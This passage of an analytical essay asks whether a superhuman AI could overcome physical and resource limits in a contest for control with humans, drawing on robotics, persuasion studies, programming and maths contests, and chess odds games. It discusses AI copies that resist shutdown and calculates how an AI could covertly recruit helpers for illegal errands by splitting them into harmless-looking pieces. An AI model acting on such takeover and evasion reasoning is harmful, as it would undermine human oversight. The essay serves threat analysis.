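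More research doesn't bring proportionally more progress, since people make the easy discoveries first and researchers working side by side duplicate some of each other's efforts. Allowing for both, the essay calculates that a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade. It rounds this up to 1,000 and adds another factor of ten for the drag of physical experiments and equipment, which makes 10,000. Even in its conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade. (A later passage in the essay gives ten billion for what seems to be the same scenario, but the lower figure is already a thousand times more than the argument needs.)

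That factor of ten for physical work is the weakest step. It assumes that more thinking can make up for slow experiments at a fixed rate. According to the bottleneck formula, it can't unless the physical work also gets faster. If half of a project is physical, ten million times as much thinking only doubles its speed. To fit a century of work into a decade, the physical half would have to go at least five times faster.

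The essay replies that progress is an average over all fields, so rapid advances in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could add up to a century's worth of progress even if particle physics made none. It adds that in slower fields, AI could reanalyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of research on designing the most informative experiments. People, perhaps managed by AI, could leave other jobs to run experiments in parallel, and robots could take over later.

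These replies make a large speed-up plausible, but the reply about averages is less useful for predicting a contest than for describing the history of technology, because a century of progress in mathematics won't win a war that depends on how many shells each side can make. A fivefold gain in physical work is also easier to believe for chemistry than for drug trials or power stations.

### Dependence on chips and electricity

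Hardware limits the growth of AI too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated in 2025 that the largest training runs could grow about 10,000-fold before they reached limits on electricity and other inputs, probably well within a decade. Even with enough electricity, a shortage of chips or data, or delays inside the hardware, could stop this growth.

Better software could continue the growth for a while without more hardware. The essay roughly estimates that language models need about 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain uses by adulthood, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. It gives about even odds that progress would accelerate if AI systems found these improvements themselves, as in Good's argument, and it expects the process to level off eventually.

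The essay predicts that, in the longer run, robots will mine materials, assemble more robots, and build power stations and chip factories. AI would then no longer depend on human workers for its hardware. But people would have to help build the first capable robots, so the essay predicts a fairly gradual start.

Until then, this dependence gives the human side some leverage in a struggle for control. Data centres are large, can't move and need a continuous supply of electricity, and the technicians who repair them can stop work. Copies in many places would make an AI harder to shut down, though every copy would still need electricity and repairs. People can't simply cut off the power everywhere, since hospitals and water pumps need it too. But an AI that disabled the people who run power stations before it had robots to replace them would soon lose its own electricity.

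### Table tennis, drones and running

Contests with robots show how far engineers have overcome machines' slowness and clumsiness. Table tennis is demanding because the ball can travel at more than 20 metres a second and often spends less than a quarter of a second in the air between shots (Mukai, Adodin and colleagues, 2026, *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players*).

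Sony has built a table tennis robot called Ace, an arm on a sliding base. In April 2025, it beat three of five elite players but lost to both professionals it faced, according to Onmanorama's *Robot ‘Ace’ outplays humans, defeats top table tennis players* (2026). It first beat a professional that December. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) gives the results from February to April 2026, when Ace played under official rules against professionals, most of whom it had not faced before.

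| Opponent | Best world ranking | Share of matches Ace won | Outside umpires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagao (women's) | 195 | 100% | no |
| Shiomi (women's), two sessions | 32 | 75%, then 100% | no |
| Ono (men's) | 296 | 0% | no |
| Okano (men's) | 179 | 100% | no |
| Kihara (women's) | 13 | 100% | yes |
| Ryuzaki (men's) | 99 | 33% | yes |
| Igarashi (men's) | 211 | 50% | yes |
| Hirano (women's) | 5 | 100% | yes |

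Ace won at least one match against seven of the eight players. (Mukai and colleagues count eight wins over nine players, apparently because Shiomi appears twice in the list.) It did much better against the women than against the men. After losing to Ace, Miu Hirano, a two-time Olympic silver medallist, thought it could rank in the top ten among women but only around 50th among men. The players also had little chance to prepare, and opponents can do better once they have studied a machine, as Go players did when they learned to beat KataGo.

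Ace's shots were about as fast as the professionals' and had less spin, so it doesn't win by hitting harder. Hirano said that in a steady rally it "doesn't make any mistakes at all", and that it reached the right position so early that she couldn't tell where the ball would go. Ace also showed none of the signs of discouragement or nerves that she uses against people. It is consistent and calm simply because it is a machine.

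In 2023, Elia Kaufmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that their drone Swift had won 15 of 25 races against three champion human pilots, using only the camera and computer it carried. Swift had trained for one course and had not learned to recover from a crash, which the pilots could sometimes do. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions at a competition in Abu Dhabi.

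Humanoid robots have improved faster at running than at almost anything else. When 21 started a half-marathon in Beijing in 2025, only six finished, as Mukherjee (2026) recalls in *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*. The winner took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds. A year later, a robot made by the phone company Honor ran the distance without remote control in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, more than three times as fast and ahead of the human world record of about 57 minutes. Mint's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, posts time faster than human world record* (2026) reports that another Honor robot finished in 48 minutes and 19 seconds under remote control. It also reports that only about 40% of the robots ran autonomously, and that one fell at the line and another hit a barrier.

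In August 2026, a humanoid robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, more than seven tenths of a second faster than Usain Bolt's record. It then slammed into a padded wall, throwing sparks from its waist (Rojas, 2026, *A Beijing track robot crossed the 100 meter line in 8.86 seconds*). Robots are also becoming less dependent on a power supply. A four-legged robot completed a marathon in 4 hours and 20 minutes on a single battery charge (Krywko, *Watch a robot dog run a marathon faster than the average human*, in *Scientific American*).

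Running records have little to do with reasoning. Cars outran people long ago, and no one concluded that cars would win every contest. But the races do show that robots' clumsiness is a poor long-term reason to think humans are safe, because the robots went from mostly failing to finish to beating the world record in a single year.

### What was built for one task

Sony's engineers designed Ace's body for table tennis. Mukai and colleagues report that no commercial industrial robot had the necessary acceleration, speed and reach, so the team measured how good players move and built an arm to match. It has eight joints, the minimum for a competitive shot. The team also used an optimisation program to redesign four parts, cutting their combined weight from 15.5 to 10.6 kilograms.

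The software is just as specialised. The network that controls Ace's rallies has about 4.5 million weights and can play nine types of shot, which combine three directions with three kinds of spin. A separate program finds serves by searching through simulated ones. *Ace! Motion Planning of Professional-Level Table Tennis Serves with a Robot Arm* (Torrente, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) describes how the robot then carries out each serve as planned, without correcting its movement. These serves won the point outright in up to 21% of attempts against elite players.

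The method behind Ace is more general than the robot. Its rally network learned by trial and error in simulation, as AlphaStar did, and Sony improved the system mainly by retraining it. But more thinking alone would not have produced the same robot. The need for real matches limited this retraining, because Ace had to play stronger players to learn how they play, and Sony used the match data to correct the simulation's model of how the ball flies and bounces. The engineers also fitted stronger motors and lighter parts.

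Humanoids are closer to a general-purpose body, but so far they play worse. In *HITTER* (2025), a humanoid returned 24 of 26 balls thrown to it and kept up a rally of 106 shots with a person, though a partner in a long rally is usually trying to keep the ball in play. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, the table tennis robots relied on ten high-speed cameras around the table rather than cameras of their own, according to Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026). A robot that depends on such a setup can't play in another building until the cameras are installed there.

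In these contests, engineers removed the physical constraint for one task at a time, and each task took a great deal of human work. People designed and trained Ace, for example. If a general AI could design and train such a machine for each new task by itself, its breadth would begin to remove physical limits too, and nothing about Ace rules that out.

### Acting through other people

An AI without a robot can still act by getting people to act for it. Stephen Hawking is the usual example of a mind that works without much of a body. Cegłowski imagined him failing to get a cat into its carrier. Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that four San Diego academics use Hawking to argue that intelligence doesn't require movement. Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and his physical limitations did not make him less intelligent.

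His life also shows that a mind in that position needs other people. Nurses fed and moved him, assistants arranged his travel, and engineers kept his speech equipment working. They did this for pay, out of admiration or love, or out of duty. Without them, he could have kept reasoning but would have had no way to publish his results.

For most purposes, an AI wouldn't need special talent to recruit help. Anyone with money can have a parcel delivered or order a chemical analysis online, and the person who does the work rarely asks what it is for. The AI would need access to money and perhaps a name to put on the order. Skill at persuasion matters more when people have a reason to refuse.

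### A test of AI persuasion against experts

The best evidence on that skill comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of the experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political instead.

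The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, spent an average of eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The other participants included professional canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations, and the winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Later, 43 of the debaters returned after eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place.

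| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached debaters | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters did slightly better after coaching, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group.

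Hackenburg and colleagues then looked for the source of the AI's lead. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation without the limits and about 12 with them. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted the size of the effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

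Most of the AI's lead came from software being faster than a human typist. Without that advantage, the AI was no longer superhuman, though it was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world. The design may also have exaggerated the effect of speed, because the human persuaders couldn't paste in text or start typing while they waited for a reply, whereas a real campaigner would have answers ready. Fatigue doesn't explain any of the gap, since the human persuaders did no worse as their conversations went on.

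In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised donations by about 21 pence compared with a neutral chat. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased them by about 7 pence. This is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people to act against their self-interest, but the sacrifice was tiny and many people are glad to support the cause.

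### From a changed opinion to lasting control

The effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This was still larger than the human persuaders' effect, which had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was indistinguishable from zero. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on new donations.

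To control people, a system would need them to keep cooperating even when doing so hurt them and others tried to talk them out of it. The participants, by contrast, had volunteered to chat with a stranger for pay and heard only one side of the argument. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the advantage might not extend to face-to-face conversations or to persuaders people know and trust. On the other hand, many people now talk to AI every week, and repeated conversations might sustain or strengthen the effect, though nobody has tested this.

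The average effect of persuasion may also be the wrong measure, because an AI needs only a few helpers for a specific physical task. Suppose one person in a thousand would agree to an illegal errand, while one in a hundred would report the request. To have an even chance of finding a helper, the AI would have to ask 693 people, and the chance that none of them would report it is about 0.1%. If better persuasion raised the share who agree to one in a hundred, the AI would need to ask only 69 people, and the chance of no report would rise to about 50%. Better persuasion could therefore matter a great deal to a secret plan even if it never gave an AI lasting influence over the public.

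The numbers are invented. An AI could improve its odds by splitting the errand into harmless-looking pieces, so that no helper had anything to report. But a plan with many steps needs many helpers, each of whom may quit, talk or make a mistake. An AI that acts through people is also bound by their physical limits, since each person gets tired and can be in only one place at a time.

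## Contests on equal terms: who won and why

When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed their AI persuader to human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Few contests include such a check. Organisers usually give people and a machine the same task and deadline, then publish a ranking, which doesn't show why the winner won.

### Telling endurance, speed, numbers and ideas apart

A machine might beat experts because it doesn't tire, works faster, tries far more ideas, or has better ideas. The reason affects what would happen in a rematch. Experts who lost to a faster machine might catch up if they had more time, and experts who lost because they were exhausted might do better after a night's sleep. Neither more time nor more rest would help much against a machine with better ideas.

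Scores recorded during the contest are the most direct evidence of whether endurance or speed decided the result. If endurance did, people's progress should slow in the later hours while the machine's continues, so the gap should open late. A machine whose advantage is speed should instead lead early and then lose ground, as the agents did in RE-Bench.

When an AI solves a problem that no human contestant solved, that suggests it had better ideas, although people who failed in seven hours might have succeeded in seventy. Organisers hardly ever test how people do with extra time, so the best evidence is usually an expert's guess.

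Computing cost gives some idea of how much the machine relied on numbers. Suppose each attempt has a probability *p* of hitting on the winning idea. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 3,000 attempts will produce at least one success 95% of the time. An idea that looks inspired may therefore be the best of several thousand ordinary guesses. Making many attempts works only if the chance of success is above zero and the machine can recognise the good guess, which is easy when a program can score every candidate, as with the warehouse's schedule.

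Speed is hard to separate from the number of attempts, because a machine that works ten times faster can make ten times as many before the deadline.

### An exhausted winner in 2025

The AtCoder World Tour Finals bring some of the world's best competitive programmers to Tokyo. In 2026 there were two divisions of 12 contestants each. In the heuristic division, everyone works on the same open-ended optimisation problem, much like the programmer's scheduling problem. In the algorithm division, contestants must find exact solutions to several mathematical problems. OpenAI sponsored the 2025 finals and entered a system in the heuristic division. Its models weren't yet good enough for the algorithm division, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

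After ten hours, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, a former OpenAI employee known as Psyho, finished first and OpenAI's system second. Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) reports that his score was about 9.5% higher. PC Gamer's *Humanity has prevailed for now says former OpenAI employee* (2025) quotes a post in which Dębiak wrote that he was "completely exhausted" and had slept ten hours in three days.

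The system led for most of the contest. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that the system started strongly, briefly lost the lead and recovered before Dębiak overtook it at the last moment. He therefore moved ahead when tiredness should have hurt him most, which is roughly what one would expect if he had better ideas but worked more slowly than the system.

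Dębiak might have won by more if he had been rested. Much of his exhaustion presumably came from lost sleep rather than from the contest itself. The other 11 human finalists finished behind the machine, so premise 1, about what holds experts back, could still be true of most of them.

### Sakana AI's win by trial and error

On 14 December 2025, an agent built by the Japanese company Sakana AI beat 804 people in a regular AtCoder heuristic contest, a result the company announced in January 2026. Contestants had four hours to write a program that planned production in a factory where some machines make apples and others make machines. Investing early in machines that build machines pays off later. In its notes, the agent compared this to compound interest, an idea from finance that its rivals would also have known.

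Sakana AI puts the total cost at about $1,300. The agent made 2,654 calls to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Google's Gemini 3 Pro. It wrote many programs at once, summarised what had worked, and used the summary to write the next batch. It submitted nothing for two hours and then went straight into first place. The eventual runner-up competed with it for the lead, but the agent stayed ahead after about two and a half hours.

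Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, expected it to be hard for language models because he thought a high score would require insight gained from experimenting. According to the logs, the agent never had that insight, and Nochide thinks people still did better on that part of the problem. The agent won by trying a vast number of promising variations, including a form of simulated annealing that he had not anticipated. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees these contests, noted that the agent and the runner-up both escaped from mediocre plans by rebuilding large parts of them at once. The agent had more varied ways of doing this.

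Numbers therefore seem to explain most of this win, although two experts found the resulting method impressive. The win was also unusual for the agent. It had entered many of these contests without winning, and its overall results put it level with the 66th-ranked active contestant.

### Both AtCoder divisions in 2026

The heuristic final of July 2026 gave people a better chance to rest. It took two days, and the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) barred submissions between 22:00 and 08:00. Work was still allowed during those hours, so an agent could in principle have kept searching overnight. Understanding AI reports that the organisers also chose a problem designed to help humans.

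OpenAI's system won anyway, and by so much that Dębiak said it had "completely demolished" the human competitors. He guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match its score, but stressed that this was hard to predict. If he is right, speed or numbers could explain the win, since extra time would make up for either. But the gap may be larger than a few days, and even a lead of that size can decide a contest with a deadline.

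The algorithm final, held the next day, is better evidence of skill. In seven hours, OpenAI's system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the runner-up scored 4,300. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) cites Dębiak's comment that these problems require a lot of thought but relatively little code. Fast typing therefore can't have mattered much.

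The system solved problems A, B and C quickly, apparently within about an hour, and then got stuck. After two hours, it had made several unsuccessful attempts at D and E. It solved D after about three hours and E later still. Dębiak observed that the AI was no longer completely helpless when it couldn't find a solution quickly. That is some evidence of endurance, since the system could still make progress after hours of failure.

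None of the 12 contestants, who were among the best programmers in the world, solved C or E in seven hours. The system solved C with little trouble but took three hours on D, which at least one contestant solved. This mismatch suggests that the system had ideas for C that people lacked, since a merely faster version of a human contestant should have found the same problems hard. But contestants decide how to divide their time, and some may hardly have tried C.

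Reports of the contest don't include how much computation the system used, so outsiders can't tell whether it found its solution to E in one long line of reasoning or in one of thousands of parallel attempts. Borys Minaiev, a former world champion in team programming who works at OpenAI, said during the contest that the system combined a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small program for scaling up test-time compute. It had no internet access.

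OpenAI also sponsored the 2026 event. Sponsorship is unlikely to have affected the scores, because AtCoder runs the submitted programs on test cases. But OpenAI decided which system to enter and how much to reveal about it. AtCoder had offered an extra 600,000 yen to anyone who beat the AI and finished first, but it ended up giving OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards.

### Times on security puzzles

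Contests with a deadline don't usually show how long each side needed. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) compares how long people and an AI system called CAI spent on 54 computer-security puzzles. In each, the solver has to find hidden text, for instance by decoding a message or examining a program. Most of the researchers work at Alias Robotics, the company that builds CAI.

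| Type of puzzle | CAI's total time | People's total time | How many times faster CAI was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensics | 7 min | 4 days 16 h | 938 |
| Reverse engineering | 9 min | 4 days 20 h | 774 |
| Robotics | 7 min | 3 days 12 h | 741 |
| Web | 9 min | 8 h 41 min | 56 |
| Miscellaneous | 28 min | 10 h 39 min | 23 |
| Exploiting flawed programs | 27 h 36 min | 21 h 30 min | 0.78 |
| Cryptography | 2 h 39 min | 1 h 15 min | 0.47 |
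| All | 31 h 15 min | 14 days 19 h | 11 |

The overall factor of 11 is misleading because the first three categories make up 88% of the human time. Without them, CAI was only about 1.4 times as fast as people. It was slower than people in the last two categories, which Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues think demand more creativity and mathematical insight.

Some of the human times look doubtful. People spent nearly ten days in total on the puzzles rated "very easy" and about three hours on those rated "insane". There may have been many more very easy puzzles, but the times also seem to include periods when people were asleep or doing something else. The robotics total is three and a half days to the second, which looks more like an estimate than a measurement. The factors in the hundreds are therefore probably too high.

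The comparison by difficulty is more believable for the harder puzzles. CAI took slightly longer than people on the "hard" puzzles and about one and a half times as long on the "insane" ones. If it were equally skilled and merely faster, it should have been faster on those too. Its speed seems to have helped mainly when the next step was fairly obvious. The times date from 2025, though, and newer models may do better on the hard puzzles.

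### First Proof and a contest that no human entered

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, uses questions that came up in real research, whereas programming contests use problems written for the contest. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's June 2026 test, in which four AI systems had 24 hours to answer ten questions without human help. About 30 experts graded the answers without knowing which system had written them.

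The best system was ProofCouncil, built by academics at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University. It is a *harness*, a program that calls language models many times and has them check each other's work. Six of its nine answers were correct or needed only minor revisions. Server errors kept it from answering the remaining question, which two other systems using the same underlying model solved. Together, the four systems solved seven of the ten questions.

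No human took the test described in the *Gulf News* article *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* (Husain, 2026). Mathematicians supplied questions they had already solved, each with a proof of at most eight pages, so a perfect human score was guaranteed. The organisers also tried the questions on several leading models, with a 30-minute limit, and none of the models solved any of the ten that made it into the test.

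A fair contest would give mathematicians who had never seen the ten questions the same 24 hours to answer them all. The questions covered ten fields, from computability theory to von Neumann algebras, and a specialist in one would be close to a beginner in several others. Judging by how long the authors needed, hardly anyone working alone would have solved six.

| Field of the question | Time the authors took | AI systems that passed |
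|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial topology | a few hours | 4 of 4 |
| Computability theory | several days | 3 of 4 |
| Metric geometry | two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
| Stochastic differential equations | 4 to 5 weeks | 1 of 4 |
| Lattice theory | 4 to 5 months | 2 of 3 |

The authors' times aren't quite comparable with the systems' 24 hours, because the authors also had to work out what to prove, while the systems received the finished statement and an instruction to prove it. The two mathematicians behind the lattice question had worked on a larger conjecture on and off for years before realising that they could prove a stronger result. Even so, the time that people need doesn't fully explain what makes a question hard for AI. Two systems did flawlessly in a day what had taken a pair of experts months, but all four failed on a question that had taken one expert a fortnight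 of part-time work.

### What the successful proofs relied on

Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports that an AI system solved at least one question by persisting with an approach that the question's authors had considered but found too tedious to pursue.

Others depended on knowledge of the literature. In 2025 Richard Schwartz published the solution to a problem about paper Möbius strips that had been open for almost 50 years. He contributed a disguised variant of that problem and wrote that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike his own. Three systems solved the variant by adapting his published proof, and at least two of them copied the letters he had used as labels. Recognising that the proof could be adapted is a real achievement, though none of the three properly credited him.

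ProofCouncil's answer to the question about stochastic differential equations is the best evidence of new ideas. It took a different route from the authors' proof and established a somewhat stronger result, and all three referees rated it essentially flawless. By contrast, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed to prove the metric geometry result by citing a nonexistent theorem that matched it exactly.

The costs suggest that extra computation helped only a little. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, asked once per question, solved five for $117. A harness from the University of California, Los Angeles, used the same model, spent $4,799 and also solved five. ProofCouncil spent $3,186 and solved six. It spent $951 on the metric geometry question alone and did not solve it.

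Extra attempts may help less here than in the apple factory because proofs are harder to score. A program can run a production plan and count the apples, but someone has to read a proof. In Moskowitz's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, Abouzaid says the difficulty of checking the answers was one of the main findings. The systems' proofs often went through routine steps in great detail and hurried past the hard ones.

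### Mathematics since June 2026

On 14 October, First Proof (2026) published results from a third set of ten questions, this time with human proofs of up to 12 pages. ProofCouncil solved nine for $1,888, and GPT-6 Astra, asked directly, solved seven for $36. The project counts each score as an improvement of two, apparently crediting ProofCouncil with the question it had lost to server errors in June. Every question was solved by at least one system.

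A harness built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, cost about $2,000 to run, more than ProofCouncil, and solved none of the questions. Its *p* in the formula was apparently so close to zero on every question that the extra computation didn't help. A less skilled rival therefore can't always catch up by spending more.

Unsolved problems are a tougher test than First Proof's questions because mathematicians have had all the extra time they wanted to work on them, sometimes decades. In May 2026, OpenAI reported a disproof of a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős, and on 1 August it reported ten more results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026). In September, it said an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours.

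On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers by the same model, covering 372 long-standing problems. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. OpenAI has not said which ones it failed on. On average, each result took as much computation as about three hours of reasoning by a publicly available model. If the failures took as much computation as the successes, the total was about 32 hours per success, which is still very little.

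If these results hold up, endurance and speed are not enough to explain them, because a slower mathematician who rested every night could have solved the same problems years ago with the right idea. But a problem can stay open for decades without anyone working on it for that long, and many open problems get little serious attention. The model could also try thousands of problems, which no person could do, and solve only some of them.

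Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. Of the 372 problems, 127 came with proofs in a form that a computer can check. OpenAI has withdrawn three papers from the rest, as thezvi (2026) notes in *New Math from OpenAI*. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told *Scientific American* that claims about a single agent solving problems in one go should count as unverified until others can use the model and replicate them. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* repeats his remarks.

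Even computer-checked proofs can cause confusion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Navier–Stokes paper didn't match its computer-checked version. Hansen thinks the checked version does solve the problem. On 26 October, OpenAI announced three further results, including a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, is mathematically sound. It has kept that 1,147-page proof private while a committee of physicists examines it.

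### Fixed rules, set tasks and nothing to seize

In all these contests, someone else chose the task. Nikhil Srivastava, one of First Proof's organisers, divides research mathematics into asking questions, developing frameworks to answer them, and solving them. In June he told Moskowitz that AI had shown aptitude only for solving them. A colleague had used AI to generate 100 questions over a few months, and one of them was really good.

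The tasks also had answers that someone could check. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* gives this as a reason for AI's rapid progress in mathematics, since a model can learn from its mistakes when every answer is right or wrong. A company choosing a new product or a government negotiating a treaty may wait years to learn whether it chose well, and even then the answer may be unclear.

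The rules also prevent contestants from interfering with each other. A finalist at AtCoder can't hide information from the others, sabotage their programs, or form an alliance against the leader. OpenAI's system didn't have to predict how Dębiak would respond to its moves, because nothing he did could affect its score.

The system also couldn't use its lead to get further ahead. In a business rivalry or a war, the leading side can use its early gains to buy equipment, hire people or take territory. OpenAI's 8,300 points gave it no further advantage, and the runner-up lost only first place. Both competitors also started the day with zero points, whereas an AI struggling with people for control would start on computers that people own.

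## Contests on unequal terms: how much disadvantage skill can offset

Chess players have long made games between unequal opponents interesting by playing with *material odds*, where the stronger player starts without one or more pieces and has to make up for them with skill. Engines (chess programs) have now played enough of these games against people that we can quantify how much missing material skill can offset, which nobody can do for the disadvantages in a war or a business rivalry.

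The numbers rely on the *Elo rating*, a score of playing strength calculated from past results. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. Against an opponent rated *d* points higher, a player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

Equally rated players each expect half a point per game, and a player rated 400 points lower expects one point in 11 games. If someone rated 1100 plays an engine rated 3549, the rating gap is 2449 points. Since 10^(2449/400) is about 1.3 million, the weaker player expects less than one point in a million games. This is a rough extrapolation, because the rating system wasn't designed for very large gaps, as a contributor to Blass's *What is the biggest odds that engines will be able to beat* warns.

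### An amateur against Stockfish

Those are the actual ratings of the blogger titotal and the chess engine Stockfish 14. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal played Stockfish to test an argument by Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster (a holder of the highest chess title). He saw little point in discussing the details of such a fight, because you can't expect to beat a superior opponent. After removing some of Stockfish's pieces, titotal won quite often.

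| Missing from Stockfish's side | Games | Share titotal won |
|---|---|---|
| Rook | about 50 | about 2% |
| Two bishops | 4 | 50% |
| Queen | 10 | 90% |

The samples are small. The rook figure rests on a single win, and two wins in four games wouldn't be surprising if the true rate were 15% or 85%. But even one win in 50 is a much higher rate than one in a million.

titotal's method with the extra queen was to avoid gross blunders and trade pieces at every opportunity. By the usual point values, titotal started with 39 points of material to Stockfish's 30, a lead of 30%. Once both sides had traded off their bishops and knights, the score was 27 to 18, a lead of 50%, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left with which to set traps.

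An advantage in resources helps little until its owner can use it, and the rook result is an example. The result looks odd at first, since a rook is nominally worth five points and two bishops six. titotal's explanation is that a rook starts in the corner and does little until late in the game. The two sides therefore fight with nearly equal forces at first, and by the time the rook could join in, Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference.

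The value of an advantage also depends on the skill of the player who has it. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who has worked on chess engines for years, as estimating that a missing knight is worth around 1,000 Elo points when the weaker player is an international master (the title below grandmaster), about 600 when a 2400-rated player faces an 1800-rated one, and perhaps 50 among eight-year-olds, who often lose pieces by accident.

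The main objection to the experiment is that Stockfish's developers built it for ordinary chess. It had no training in playing without a queen, and it chose its moves as if titotal would find the best replies. A stronger player who knows the opponent is an amateur would set traps that a master would see through. titotal partly concedes this and suggests that a human grandmaster might do better than the engine at rook odds, because he could pick positions an amateur finds difficult.

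### The same knight, four years apart

In April 2020, the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon started each game a knight ahead of Komodo, the 2019 computer world champion, and won the match 5–1. Each side had 15 minutes per game plus ten seconds per move. Doggers reports in *Smerdon Beats Komodo 5-1 With Knight Odds* that it was the first formal match on record in which a grandmaster accepted an extra knight at that speed.

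In *Knight Slays Dragon*, Smerdon puts the rating gap between him and Komodo at 900 points, which means he would expect to score about half a point in 100 ordinary games. With an extra knight he scored five out of six, which corresponds to being 280 points stronger. The knight was therefore worth nearly 1,200 Elo points to him, though luck over six games makes that estimate rough. He lost the first game after blundering the extra piece back. After that he simplified at all costs, even giving up a pawn to trade queens. On the second day he chose an opening that blocks the centre with pawns and leaves little room for tactics. He had also reminded himself that he would improve from game to game and the engine would not, although Kaufman, of Komodo's team, did adjust its choice of openings overnight.

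By autumn 2024, a different engine, Leela Chess Zero, had reversed the result. It is an open-source program based on the ideas behind DeepMind's AlphaZero, and its developers had produced a version for knight odds. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that it scored 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, playing at the same speed as in Smerdon's match. The engine's share of the points rose from one sixth in Smerdon's match to five sixths. The size of the change is uncertain because the match was unofficial and the opponent was a different grandmaster, but those differences alone can't explain it.

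Leela's developers trained its network on games at knight odds against a program that imitated strong human play. They later changed how the engine searches for moves, for a reason that bears directly on the objection to titotal's experiment. An ordinary search assumes that the opponent will reply about as well as the engine would. That assumption badly hurts the play of an engine without a queen, because a perfect opponent would always win.

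Joshi (2025) found in *Search-contempt* that more computation can even make such an engine worse. His alternative estimates the opponent's likely replies from a brief search and keeps that estimate fixed while the engine searches deeper for its own moves, so the simulated opponent can still make mistakes. Joshi tested both methods against the same opponent, with the engine playing without a queen.

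| Positions examined per move | Games won, ordinary search | Games won, Joshi's method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Joshi credits the method with about 150 Elo points against people online. So titotal's 90% partly reflected how badly Stockfish suited the task. But the improvement didn't require general reasoning. Leela's odds versions got better because people trained them on the right kind of game and gave them a more realistic model of the opponent.

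### Rook and queen odds

In May 2025, the knight-odds version played Hikaru Nakamura, then the world number two, at *blitz*, in which each player has only a few minutes. It won 14–2, as The Spectator also reported. Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, reports that Nakamura won the first game, drew two and lost 13. This was good by the standards of his peers, since players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 earlier games without winning any.

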